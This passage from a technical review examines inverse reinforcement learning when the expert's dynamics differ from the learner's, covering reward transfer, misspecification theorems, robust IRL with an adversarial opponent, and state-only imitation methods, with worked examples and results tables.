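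As the theory predicts, stronger wind increased θ₂ and improved transfer, especially to the grid with shifted actions. The learner still needed a lot of data for a grid with 36 cells, as even the smallest data set contains 100,000 decisions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, because the algorithm tries to match the observed visit frequencies, including their noise. They suggest using a reward with fewer parameters.

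If the experts themselves deviate from the entropy-regularised model, the guarantee gains an error term that more demonstrations can't remove.

### Rewards that err on the low side

Theorem 3.10 covers every possible target, but planning in one target requires less. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use the fact that underestimating a reward does less harm than overestimating it. Suppose r̂ is nowhere higher than r, and the optimal policy π⋆ scores at most ε less under r̂ than under r. Let π̂ be optimal for r̂. Then

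J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r̂(π̂) ≥ J_r̂(π⋆) ≥ J_r(π⋆) − ε

so the regret is at most ε. The learned reward can be far too low everywhere else, as long as it is accurate where the best policy goes. Their algorithm therefore lowers its estimates where data are scarce.

Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee to a target environment that is sufficiently similar to the source. A reward on states and actions that never exceeds the true one will not exceed it under any dynamics. But the best policy in the target may visit states where the source data are sparse and r̂ is much too low, so the guarantee needs some similarity between the environments.

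The guarantee covers errors of estimation and leaves the ambiguity of the reward aside. For an expert who never takes second-best actions, and with episodes of fixed length, every feasible reward has the form

V(s) − Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a)

where V is some value function and A is a penalty of at least 0 that applies only to actions the expert avoids. Zhao and colleagues estimate the rule that turns V and A into a reward. The demonstrations don't determine which V and A are the expert's, so a user who chooses the wrong pair obtains an accurate estimate of the wrong reward.

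### Learning the reward and planning together

Most methods first learn a reward in the source environment and then treat it as fixed when planning in the target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this modular approach with a coupled one that solves both problems at once. The learner has transitions from a noisy expert in the source environment and transitions from any policy in the target, but sees no rewards in either.

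The expert's policy leaves one number per state undetermined, so Hao and colleagues assume that the designer knows the reward g(s) of one anchor action a₀ in every state. (Their formulation also allows a known average over several actions.) With α = 1, the learner solves

q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) q(s′,a₀)

and recovers the reward as

r̂(s,a) = q(s,a) − q(s,a₀) + g(s)

If g is correct, q(s,a₀) is minus the expert's soft value of the state, which is the missing number.

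A fitted q never satisfies its equation exactly, and the mismatch between the two sides is called the residual. In the modular approach, an error Δ in q changes the reward in proportion to Δ, and the planner then optimises the wrong reward.

The coupled approach uses the residual to correct the target equation. With the right transition law, the residual is −(I − γP_μ)Δ, where P_μ averages over the next state and takes the anchor action there. Applying the inverse of I − γP_μ to the residual gives −Δ, which exactly cancels the reward error when carried through the reward formula. Hao and colleagues show that solving both sets of equations jointly makes this correction automatically and leaves only smaller effects of the residual, such as those proportional to the squared error.

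Errors in the estimated source transitions do not cancel, because the inverse depends on them, and sampling errors in the target do not cancel either. The coupled approach also solves a larger problem, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that it does better with every finite data set. Their regret bounds for both approaches shrink with the fourth root of the number of transitions, so halving a bound takes 16 times as much data. Hao and colleagues also assume that the source data cover the states and actions that the best target policy visits.

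The experiments tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in how patients respond, in the discount factor and in the temperature. The learner had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each, and the anchor was to give no treatment.

| Target temperature | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled | Squared error of state values, modular | Squared error of state values, coupled |
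|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

The coupled approach reduced error in the estimated values by about 90 per cent but reduced regret by only 1 to 4 per cent. It is therefore much more useful for estimating how well a treatment policy will work than for choosing the policy.

A third version started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction. It had the same regret as the coupled approach at the lowest temperature, 0.168, but its reward error was 18.6, against 5.6 for the modular approach and 4.8 for the coupled one. The larger error came mostly from the no-treatment action. The formula subtracts q(s,a₀) from the value of every action, so an error in that term shifts all the rewards in that state.

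### What a wrong normalisation costs

These results measure regret under the reward that the normalisation selects. If the designer's assumption about the anchor action is wrong, regret under the patient's true reward can be much higher, and more data does not reduce the extra regret.

The cost follows from the two equations above. Suppose the designer sets g(s) = 0, but the anchor action's true reward is c(s). Let C(s) be the discounted sum of c along the path of an agent that always takes the anchor action in the source environment. Even with unlimited data, the learner recovers

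r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) C(s′) − C(s)

This is the averaged shaping term from the beginning of the report, with the anchor errors as the potential. If c is the same in every state, C is constant and the error is harmless. If c varies between states, C can vary by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much.

In one example, a patient is either well or ill. Being ill has a reward of −1 per step, treatment subtracts another 0.5, and γ is 0.9. In the source environment, treatment cures the patient at once, an untreated ill patient stays ill, and a well patient stays well. The designer wrongly assumes that the reward for not treating is always 0, when it is −1 for an ill patient. C is then −10 for an ill patient and 0 for a well one, so the learned reward for treating an ill patient is −1.5 + 10 + 0 = 8.5, which includes the value of being cured.

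Now suppose the target is a resistant strain on which the drug has no effect. The best policy is to leave the patient untreated, which gives a total of −10. A planner with the learned reward treats the patient at every step and gets −15, the worst possible outcome. If the drug still worked at least 6 per cent of the time, treatment would be the right choice and the error would cause no regret.

Some common normalisations are wrong for whole classes of tasks. Hao and colleagues list a sum-to-zero rule, which assumes that the rewards of all actions in a state add up to 0. In the three-state example, where the only reward is 1 per step in G, this rule produces 4.5 for action L, −4.5 for action R and 0 in G and D. The planner therefore takes L whatever the dynamics are, and loses 9 when the actions swap destinations. Any task that rewards being in certain states violates the rule, because every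 action in those states is rewarded.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations under several transition laws can replace an assumption about an anchor action, but some laws are more informative than others. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose laws one at a time from a finite list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's α is known.

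How much information a transition law provides depends on how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to small changes in each reward weight. A law provides no information about changes to the weights that amount to shaping under that law. After a warm-up that goes through the list of laws in turn, the learner picks the law that adds the most information relative to what it already has. This law also has the highest current upper bound on regret.

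After n rounds with m trajectories each, the regret under every law on the list is at most of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm)

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the listed laws can reveal together, and d⋆ is a similar dimension that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The regret is proportional to the square of the reward error, which itself falls with the square root of the number of trajectories, so doubling the data halves the bound. The bound that follows from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorems falls only with the square root of the data.

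The length of the list affects the warm-up but not the rate afterwards. For a learner that cycles through the list, the bound contains the number of laws in place of d_U, so choosing actively has a better guarantee only if the list is longer than d_U. Villin and colleagues' random environments have 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 laws. In these environments d_U is at least 80, so the theory does not explain the gains they measured.

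For a law outside the list, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that matter under the new law but that no listed law reveals. In the three-state example, the reward for being in S is one such direction. This extra term is a bias that does not shrink with more demonstrations and that only a better list can remove.

The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from the maze test, where the learner could choose among 100 mazes. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the same regret as going through the mazes in turn with 100. The theorem covers only the version with a warm-up, which took about 60 trajectories to catch up. Nobody can compute the warm-up length that the theorem requires, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget for the warm-up.

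The active learner often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. A noisy expert wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows that the reachable cells are equally good. Demonstrations in environments where the task is impossible can therefore be useful.

In the random environments, Villin and colleagues also measured the worst regret on 1,000 laws that were not on the list, after 100 trajectories. The table shows this regret multiplied by 100. The laws on the first list differ from each other by similar amounts, while the second list mixes similar and very different laws. Environment design is an earlier active method that picks the law where it expects the current reward to do worst.

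| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each law in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, one policy for all laws | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copied policy, one law | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned reward, one law | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the uniformly diverse list, how the learner chooses among the laws hardly matters, as long as it uses several. On the mixed list, active choice cuts regret by about a third compared with going through the laws in turn.

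With demonstrations from only one law, learning an unrestricted state-action reward did worse than copying the expert's policy on both lists.

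## What happens when the expert's dynamics are modelled wrongly

So far the learner has had the right transition law P for the expert's environment, or a good estimate of it. In practice it uses a different law, P̂. Its simulator may be crude, or the expert may have driven a car with different brakes from the one the learner models. The expert may also be wrong about the dynamics. Even a perfect physical model is then the wrong P̂, because the expert's choices follow from the dynamics it believes in.

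If the learner infers the reward using a wrong model P̂ of the expert's dynamics, the reward is wrong from the start and can mislead a planner even in the source environment. This problem is separate from transfer, where the learner infers the reward under the correct dynamics.

### How a wrong law gets into the reward

Take an entropy-regularised expert with soft value function V and a reward on states and actions. If the learner uses P̂ but otherwise reconstructs the reward correctly, it obtains

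r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ [ P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) ] V(s′)

The extra term has the same form as the transfer error e(s,a), with P̂ in place of P′ and V in place of the potential. The learner doesn't have access to V, but using another function in its place only adds shaping that doesn't change the optimal policy under P̂.

In the three-state example, the expert prefers L to R by 9 because L leads to the good state G and R to the bad state D. A learner that believes both actions lead to G cannot explain this preference by where they lead, so it gives R an immediate penalty of 9.

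False beliefs can produce stranger results. Suppose the floor by the stairwell is wet, so the robot slips off the short path one time in ten, but the expert thinks the floor is dry. It takes the short path 88 per cent of the time, which implies that it values this path 2 higher than the long route. An observer who knows that the floor is wet, and that arriving is worth 10 by the short path and 8 by the long one, looks for the value x of a fall that would explain this:

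0.9 × 10 + 0.1x − 8 = 2

The solution is x = 10, so the observer concludes that the expert likes falling down the stairs as much as reaching the charger, when the true reward for a fall is −100. A planner that uses the inferred reward takes the short path on the wet floor and gets −1 instead of 8.

### No robustness to any error in the transition law

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate analyse the problem for general behavioural models, which are rules that turn a reward into a policy, such as perfect optimality or entropy regularisation. They call a model robust to an error if a learner that uses it is still guaranteed to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Theorem 3.7 states that a model is not robust to any error in the transition law if its policy is unaffected by S′-redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on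 the next state but preserves its expected value for each state and action. The guarantee fails even if P̂ and P differ for only one action in one state.

Nearly all models meet this condition, because S′-redistribution doesn't change the expected return of any policy. By contrast, a wrong temperature α is harmless in this framework because it only rescales the reward.

Skalse and Abate later illustrated the theorem with a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery grid, the action "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose the true reward is −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal step right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. "Right" then gives an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the expert keeps moving right.

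Suppose the expert acts on a slippery grid, but the learner assumes there is no slipping and infers a reward of, say, 1 for a straight step right. On a grid that really has no slipping, this reward leads the agent right, although the true reward would lead it left. The inferred reward can also fail on the slippery grid. Diagonal steps never occur under the assumed dynamics, so the learner may give a diagonal step right any reward. If it chooses −10, the action "right" has an average reward of (1 − 10 − 10)/3 ≈ −6.3 over the straight step and the two diagonal ones, and the agent avoids it.

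Theorem 3.7 only concerns whether the optimal policies are identical. The 2022 paper presumed that a nearly correct model of the dynamics would lead to similar policies, but left the analysis to later work.

### Small errors in the law, large errors in the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* analyses this case. Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. For almost all pairs of rewards, the distance is close to 0.5. According to Theorem 5, if the modelled dynamics P̂ differ from the true dynamics P, however slightly, a model that is invariant to S′-redistribution cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds whichever dynamics are used to compare the rewards.

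To prove this, first suppose the comparison uses P̂. Because P and P̂ differ, some reward R† averages 0 for every state and action under P but not under P̂. An expert acting under P behaves the same way whether its reward is R† or −R†. Under P̂, these two rewards rank all policies in opposite order, so the distance between them is 1, and any reward the learner returns is at least 0.5 away from one of them. If the comparison instead uses another law, some R† averages 0 under P̂ but not under that law, so the learner couldn't tell R† from −R† even if its model of the expert were correct.

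As in the earlier example of S′-redistribution, a small error in the dynamics has a large effect only if R† contains extreme values. If each action has two outcomes, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 under P but 0.49 and 0.51 under P̂, then a reward between −1 and 1 that averages 0 under P averages at most 0.02 under P̂. With γ = 0.9, no policy could then score more than 0.2 under R†.

The distance hides this difference because it rescales each reward before comparing them, so a preference that can matter by at most 0.2 counts as much as one that matters by 10. A related theorem in the same paper shows that opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies under any continuous behavioural model. This is obvious for rewards close to zero, but requiring a minimum reward size doesn't prevent it, because one can add a large shaping term to a tiny reward.

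Both theorems are worst-case results, so a single troublesome pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They do not show that typical errors are this large. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering only a restricted class of rewards might avoid some of these results, provided the class still contains the true reward.

### Does the theorem hold for state-only rewards?

The proof of Theorem 5 uses a reward R† that depends on the next state, so it does not directly cover r(s,a) or r(s). For r(s,a), a shaping term averaged over the dynamics can replace R†. U_P is the set of these shaping terms under P. If it contains a reward that is not in U_P̂, an expert acting under P cannot reveal that reward's sign, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The theorem therefore extends to state-action rewards unless P and P̂ have the same shaping terms.

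For state-only rewards, the proof fails if both transition laws meet the condition of Cao and colleagues. The expert's behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant, so there is no R† to confuse with −R†. But a small error in the transition law can still reverse the inferred reward.

Suppose that in the three-state example, L leads to G with probability 0.51 and R leads to G with probability 0.49. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert takes L about 54.5 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 0.18. If a learner swaps the two probabilities, an error of only two percentage points in each, the expert appears to slightly prefer the action that leads to D more often under the learner's model. The learner therefore infers that the reward per step is 1 higher in D than in G, when it is actually 1 higher in G.

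The same size of error does little harm if the actions have distinct effects. If L always leads to G and R never does, a learner that models L as leading to G 98 per cent of the time infers a reward difference of 1.02 instead of 1. The harm depends on the error in the modelled dynamics relative to the difference between the actions' effects.

Another advantage of state-only rewards is that the learner may find that none of them fits if its model of the dynamics is wrong. Suppose there is a second state with the same two actions, L and R, and the learner has swapped their effects in that state only. The expert's choices then seem to imply that G is better in the first state and that D is better in the second. No state-only reward can explain both, which warns the learner that its model is wrong. A reward on states and actions can explain any noisy policy under any dynamics, so the learner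 never gets this warning.

### A bound on lost performance

Viano and colleagues bound how much a mismatch in dynamics can hurt a learner that sees only how often the expert visits each state. The expert acts optimally under dynamics P, and the learner acts under P̂. The learner looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often in its own environment as the expert does in the source environment.

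Let π₂ be the resulting policy and π₁ the policy it would have learned from an expert in its own environment. Theorem 1 states that

|J(π₁) − J(π₂)| ≤ γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² · d(P, P̂)

Both scores use the learner's own dynamics and the true reward, which depends only on the state. |R|max is the largest absolute reward. The distance d(P, P̂) is the largest value of Σₛ′ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| over all states and actions. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice δ, the share of probability from the earlier regret bound.

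With a state-only reward, a policy's score depends only on how often it visits each state. So π₁ scores as much as the best policy in the learner's environment, and π₂ scores as much as the expert does in its own. The gap between them is the difference between the best possible scores in the two environments. At each step, the values of the states an action may lead to differ by at most 2|R|max/(1 − γ), so moving a share d/2 of the probability changes the expected value by at most γ|R|max d/(1 − γ). Summing this over all discounted steps gives the bound's second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

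Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and support this with an example that has a single risky step at the start. With |R|max = 1, the gap in this example is γd/(1 − γ), which is 1 − γ times the bound, or a tenth of it for γ = 0.9. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d, but it does not reach the bound.

The loss comes much closer to the bound when there is a risk of failure at every step. Suppose state G gives a reward of 1 per step, and state D gives −1 per step and has no exit. In G, the agent can stay or leave for D. In the expert's environment, "stay" fails 1 per cent of the time and drops the agent into D, while in the learner's environment it never fails. The expert always chooses to stay. To visit the states as often as the expert does, the learner has to leave G on purpose 1 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its discounted return by about 1.65,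 compared with a bound of 1.8. As the risk of failure shrinks, the ratio of loss to bound approaches 1, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

Like the earlier regret bound, this one becomes uninformative at small δ when the horizon is long. It exceeds the largest possible loss once δ is above (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 11 per cent for γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent for γ = 0.99.

Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment must be. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, keeping the loss below 10 out of a possible 200 requires a simulator that misplaces no more than about 0.05 per cent of the probability for any action. Running the policy in the real environment afterwards can add as much loss again.

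The bound also assumes that some policy in the learner's environment can match the expert's state frequencies. Theorem 2 in the same paper gives a rank test for this, but the test doesn't require probabilities to be non-negative. Suppose the expert always reaches G, while in the learner's environment L leads there 60 per cent of the time and R 40 per cent. With the factor γ that the printed matrix omits, the equations behind the test have a solution, but it gives L a probability of 3 and R a probability of −2. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a match but not sufficient.

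Viano and colleagues tested five grid worlds, adding random jumps to any cell in the expert's environment with a probability of up to 20 per cent. The standard method scored worse as the expert's noise level differed more from the learner's, consistent with the theorem. Their robust algorithm, which trains against an opponent that sometimes takes over the agent's actions, was less affected by the mismatch.

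### Why the two results are compatible

By Theorem 5, a tiny error in the dynamics can make the inferred reward completely wrong, judged by how it ranks all policies after rescaling. By Theorem 1, the loss is at most proportional to the error, but that theorem concerns only the score of one policy in one environment, and its proof doesn't use the inferred reward.

In the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the inferred reward is the opposite of the true one, so the distance is 1. No policy in the learner's environment can lose more than 0.18, because the actions hardly affect the outcome there. But if someone uses this reward in an environment where L always leads to G and R always leads to D, the planner goes to D and loses 9.

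The reverse can happen too. The learner that leaves G on purpose loses 1.65, but the reward it infers still ranks G above D. A planner that used this reward without an entropy bonus would stay in G forever and lose nothing.

Viano and colleagues warn against inferring a reward in a training environment and then planning with it in the learner's own environment. The result would depend on how close the training environment is to the expert's, which the learner doesn't know. Theorem 1 is therefore no evidence that a reward inferred under the wrong dynamics will transfer.

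### Estimating dynamics or beliefs together with the reward

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics P can try to estimate them at the same time as the reward, as Herman and colleagues did in 2016. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine inferred the expert's beliefs about the dynamics from its behaviour, and Gong and Zhang (2020) studied reward learning when those beliefs are biased. Viano and colleagues point out that such estimates have limited accuracy, so some mismatch always remains.

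If the expert's beliefs are correct, its recorded trajectories are evidence about the dynamics, but they contain the least evidence about the actions it avoids. In the original three-state example, the expert takes R once in about 8,100 visits to S. After 1,000 visits, the learner has probably never seen where R leads. If it assumes that R leads to G half the time, it infers that the rewards of G and D differ by 2 instead of 1. Joint estimation can help, because the expert's avoidance of R suggests that R leads somewhere bad. But the learner can use this clue only if it already knows something about which states are bad.

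More recent methods, such as those of Zhan and colleagues (2024) and Hao and colleagues (2026), estimate the dynamics from recorded transitions, and so assume that the expert's beliefs match reality. More data would not correct the reward in the stairwell example, because it would only be further evidence that the floor is wet.

Behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from rewards. For an unrestricted reward on states and actions, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that explains any noisy policy under any transition law, so the expert's choices contain no information about its beliefs. A restricted reward leaves a similar problem. In the stairwell example, let q be the probability of slipping that the expert believes in. If the observer knows neither q nor the value x of a fall, the preference of 2 for the short path implies

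(1 − q) × 10 + qx − 8 = 2, or q(x − 10) = 0

Either the expert doesn't expect to slip, or it would be as happy to fall as to arrive.

A preference for simpler explanations is not enough to learn both a reward and a behavioural model from a single data set, according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite. The three-state example shows why. An expert who wants to reach G and believes that L leads to G behaves exactly like one who wants to reach D and believes that L leads to D, and neither explanation is simpler than the other.

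The learner could also use a more realistic model of the expert, drawn from psychology or learned from data. Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis considers both approaches and concludes that they can reduce the error but never eliminate it.

Outside information can settle the question. If the observer knows that a fall is worth −100, the equation above gives q = 0, so the expert must think the floor is dry. A learner could also estimate the expert's beliefs on tasks with known rewards and then use them on tasks with unknown ones. This only works if the beliefs stay the same from task to task and have few unknown parameters. The expert's policy on one task can determine far fewer parameters than an unrestricted transition law has.

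Another option is to change what the expert believes, for example by telling it that the floor is wet and that the robot will slip one time in ten. If the expert had not expected to slip, it would now take the short path about once in 8,100 attempts, whereas if it didn't mind falling, it would still take it 88 per cent of the time.

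## Learning algorithms that allow for different dynamics

A learner that knows little about the expert's dynamics can prepare for a range of possible dynamics instead of estimating the true ones. Viano and colleagues built an IRL algorithm on this idea, and later work on imitation learning has extended it. Nearly all of these methods return a policy rather than a reward that can be reused elsewhere.

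### An opponent that causes accidents

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stays forever in state G, where the reward is 1 per step, or state D, where it is −1. The action that leads to G fails 10 per cent of the time in the expert's environment, ending in D, but never fails in the learner's. A learner that matches the expert's state frequencies has to go to D on purpose one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its expected return from 9 to 7.2.

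The robust maximum causal entropy IRL algorithm of Viano and colleagues attributes the visits to D to an opponent. At each step of training, the opponent takes control of the agent with probability p and chooses the worst action for the current reward. With p = 0.1, the opponent accounts for every visit to D, so the learner can match the expert while always choosing G itself. When the learner then acts without the opponent, it loses no reward.

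The opponent stands in for uncertainty about the dynamics. Let P′ be the transition law of the learner's environment. Viano and colleagues want a policy that does well under every law of the form

(1 − p) P′ + p P̄

where P̄ can be any transition law. (Their paper writes α for 1 − p.) The learner can only practise under P′, so they replace P̄ with an opponent that picks from the learner's own actions. This opponent is weaker than an arbitrary P̄, because it can't move the agent to a state that none of the agent's actions could reach.

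The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Solve the game between the learner and the opponent for the current reward r̂(s).
2. Compute how often the agent visits each state when the learner acts with probability 1 − p and the opponent with probability p.
3. Raise r̂ in states that the agent visits less often than the expert does, and lower it in states that the agent visits more often.
4. Return to step 1 until the frequencies match.

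The first step uses value iteration. If a is the learner's action and b the opponent's, then

Q(s,a,b) = r̂(s) + γ Σₛ′ [ (1 − p) P′(s′|s,a) + p P′(s′|s,b) ] V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp( min_b Q(s,a,b) )

The learner chooses a with probability proportional to exp(min_b Q(s,a,b)). The opponent's part of the sum doesn't depend on a, so the opponent affects the ranking of actions only indirectly, by lowering the value of states where a single bad action does a lot of harm. The learner therefore avoids getting into those states.

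### When a matching policy exists

The algorithm can only converge if the learner is able to match the expert's state frequencies, ρ_E. To check this, let x(s,a) be the frequency with which the learner would take action a in state s, and μ the distribution over starting states. A matching policy exists exactly when some x satisfies

x(s,a) ≥ 0 and Σₐ x(s,a) = ρ_E(s)

ρ_E(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s,a) P′(s′|s,a)

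where ρ_E sums to 1. These conditions are linear, so a designer who knows P′ can check them with linear programming before training. The rank test from the previous section lacks the condition x ≥ 0. Viano and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition, that the matrix in the test has full rank. No environment with more than one action meets it. The probabilities of the next states sum to 1, so one row of the matrix is always a combination of the others.

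An opponent makes matching harder because it chooses a share p of the learner's actions. In the example with p = 0.2, the agent reaches G at most 80 per cent of the time, while the expert reaches it 90 per cent of the time. The algorithm keeps raising the reward for G, and the learner ends up choosing G every time, so an opponent that is too strong does no harm here. With p = 0.05, however, the learner still goes to D about 5 per cent of the time and loses 0.95.

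Viano and colleagues prove that the loss in this example disappears if p equals the probability of failure. Their proof uses an opponent that steers towards the state the expert visits less often. If the expert's action failed more than half the time, the opponent would steer towards G, and the proof would no longer work. The algorithm can't distinguish an expert who often has accidents from one who prefers D.

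### How strong should the opponent be?

If the learner has a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics, Viano and colleagues recommend setting p to about δ, the largest share of probability that differs between those dynamics and the learner's own. They report that with a weaker opponent, performance falls in proportion to the mismatch, as it does with the standard method, while a stronger opponent reduces performance slightly.

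The theory gives less guidance on choosing p. When a match exists, the robust algorithm's lost performance is at most the bound from the previous section plus 2p|R|max/(1 − γ)². With p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this extra term alone is 20, the largest possible loss. When no match exists, a different bound applies, and the value of p that minimizes it is at most δ/2, half of what the practical rule recommends.

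The recommendation also depends on a claim that holds only in special cases. Viano and colleagues equate the set of laws (1 − p)P′ + pP̄ with the set of all laws that differ from P′ by a share of at most p. The two sets are the same if P′ is deterministic, but they can differ if it is not. Suppose an action in the learner's environment leads to each of two states with probability ½, and p = 0.1. Every law in the first set then gives each state a probability of at least 0.45. This excludes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, although they differ from P′ by only 0.1.

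An opponent can therefore add random jumps to the learner's environment but cannot remove any. If random jumps happen 10 per cent of the time in the learner's environment and 5 per cent in the expert's, the practical rule gives p ≈ 0.05, but the mixture set doesn't contain the expert's dynamics until p reaches 0.5.

### Grid worlds and a continuous task

Four of the five grid worlds mentioned in the previous section have a separate reward for each cell. In the fifth, ObjectWorld, a neural network represents the reward, which depends on the distance to coloured objects. A cell within three steps of a blue object has a reward of −2, unless it is also within two steps of a green one, in which case the reward is 0. All other cells have a reward of −1.

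The learner's environment also had random jumps, with a probability of 0, 5 or 10 per cent. The robust algorithm used p = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. Viano and colleagues plot the scores but don't list them. The robust algorithm's scores stayed close to those of a policy trained on the true reward, even when the expert's environment was noisier than the learner's.

When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust algorithm sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. Viano and colleagues attribute this to robust training being too cautious. Another possible reason is that the opponent can't represent an environment with less noise than the learner's own.

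The main comparison uses the p that gave the robust algorithm the highest true reward, but a user without a reward function couldn't choose p this way. The test also differs from the theory, because the expert's accidental jumps can end anywhere on the grid but the opponent can only move the agent to a neighbouring cell. The good results suggest the opponent doesn't need to reproduce these jumps exactly, as long as it frees the learner from having to imitate them.

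The continuous version replaces value iteration with policy-gradient methods and builds on relative entropy IRL, which can learn without a model of the dynamics. Viano and colleagues ran it on a continuous grid world with the same noise levels and five seeds, and the robust version again did better than the standard one. This was a navigation task, so the result is weak evidence about robots with many joints.

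### What happens to the reward

The robust algorithm returns the learner's policy and also produces a state-only reward. This reward explains the expert's behaviour only in combination with the opponent, and Viano and colleagues note that several rewards can lead to the same policy. In the example with p = 0.1, an exact match requires an infinite difference in reward between G and D, because an entropy-regularised learner would otherwise sometimes choose D.

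In this example, the standard method's reward would have been good enough, because it ranks G above D and a planner without an entropy bonus always chooses G. Only the method's policy is wrong, because it copies the expert's accidents. But if the expert's action failed more than half the time, the standard method would infer that D is better than G, and the reward would be wrong too.

### States the learner cannot reach

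An opponent doesn't help a learner that is physically unable to follow the expert. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose motors have different torque limits or friction from a person's muscles, so no action reproduces the person's movement. The learner then can't match the expert's pairs of successive states, so *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) trains an "advisor" policy in the learner's own environment. When the expert's next state is out of reach, the advisor aims for a reachable state close to it, and the learner imitates the advisor instead of the expert.

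Another option is to discard the demonstrations that the learner can't follow. The survey describes a method by Cao and Sadigh that learns a model of which action produces a given transition. The model returns "None" when no action does, and the learner imitates only the feasible demonstrations. According to the survey, such a model can be difficult to learn accurately.

Matching the expert can be undesirable even when it is possible. Suppose the expert demonstrates on the wet floor and takes the long route to the charger, which is worth 8. A learner on the dry floor could copy this route exactly, but it would miss the short path, which is now worth 10. An opponent wouldn't help, because the expert chose the detour deliberately. To do better, the learner has to know why the expert avoided the short path, which is the original argument for learning a reward.

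### Imitating from states alone

*State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) avoids giving the learner impossible targets by having it imitate its own best attempts. The algorithm, I2L, keeps a buffer of five of the learner's own trajectories. A critic network scores each new trajectory by how closely its states resemble the expert's. The new trajectory replaces the lowest-scoring one in the buffer if it scores higher.

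I2L then runs AIRL with the buffer in place of the expert's demonstrations. The buffer includes the learner's own actions, which AIRL needs and the demonstrations lack. Every transition in the buffer is also possible in the learner's environment. As the buffer improves, the learner gets closer to the expert without having to copy transitions it can't make.

Gangwani and Peng gave the learner a single demonstration of 1,000 states and changed one physical property at a time. They halved gravity, doubled the body's density or tripled the friction in its joints. The table shows average scores over eight runs for I2L and for GAIfO, which matches pairs of successive states directly.

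| Body | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

GAIfO does about as well as I2L on the ant when gravity is the same, so its collapse at half gravity comes from the mismatch in gravity. I2L also loses about half its score on the ant. Some of that drop may be because the task is harder, since the best possible score can change with gravity.

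The original GAIL and AIRL generally did worse than I2L under changed dynamics. They had access to the expert's actions, but actions from the old environment were of little use in the new one.

I2L returns a policy. The function f(s,a) in its discriminator ends up as the soft advantage function of the buffer's policy, so it doesn't transfer, as in unrestricted AIRL. A third environment would therefore require running I2L again.

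### Training for several environments

*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain et al., 2025) reviews several ways to prepare a policy for changed dynamics. RIME learns one policy from experts in several environments by minimising a measure of how much it differs from all of them. ADAIL gives the policy an encoding of the current dynamics. DYNAIL uses limited experience in the target environment to distinguish the new dynamics from the original ones, and adapts the policy accordingly. All three methods produce policies and need to practise in at least one environment.

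When the best action depends on the dynamics, a single policy cannot be optimal in every environment unless it can detect which one it is in. A learned reward lets a planner find a different policy for each environment. In the tests by Villin and colleagues described earlier, every method that learned a reward from several transition laws had a lower worst-case regret than RIME.

Agrawal and colleagues study a stricter case in which the learner has only demonstrations from one environment and can't practise anywhere. Their method, BE-DROIL, looks for the policy π that solves

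min_π max_P̃ E[ L(π(·|s), π_E(·|s)) ]

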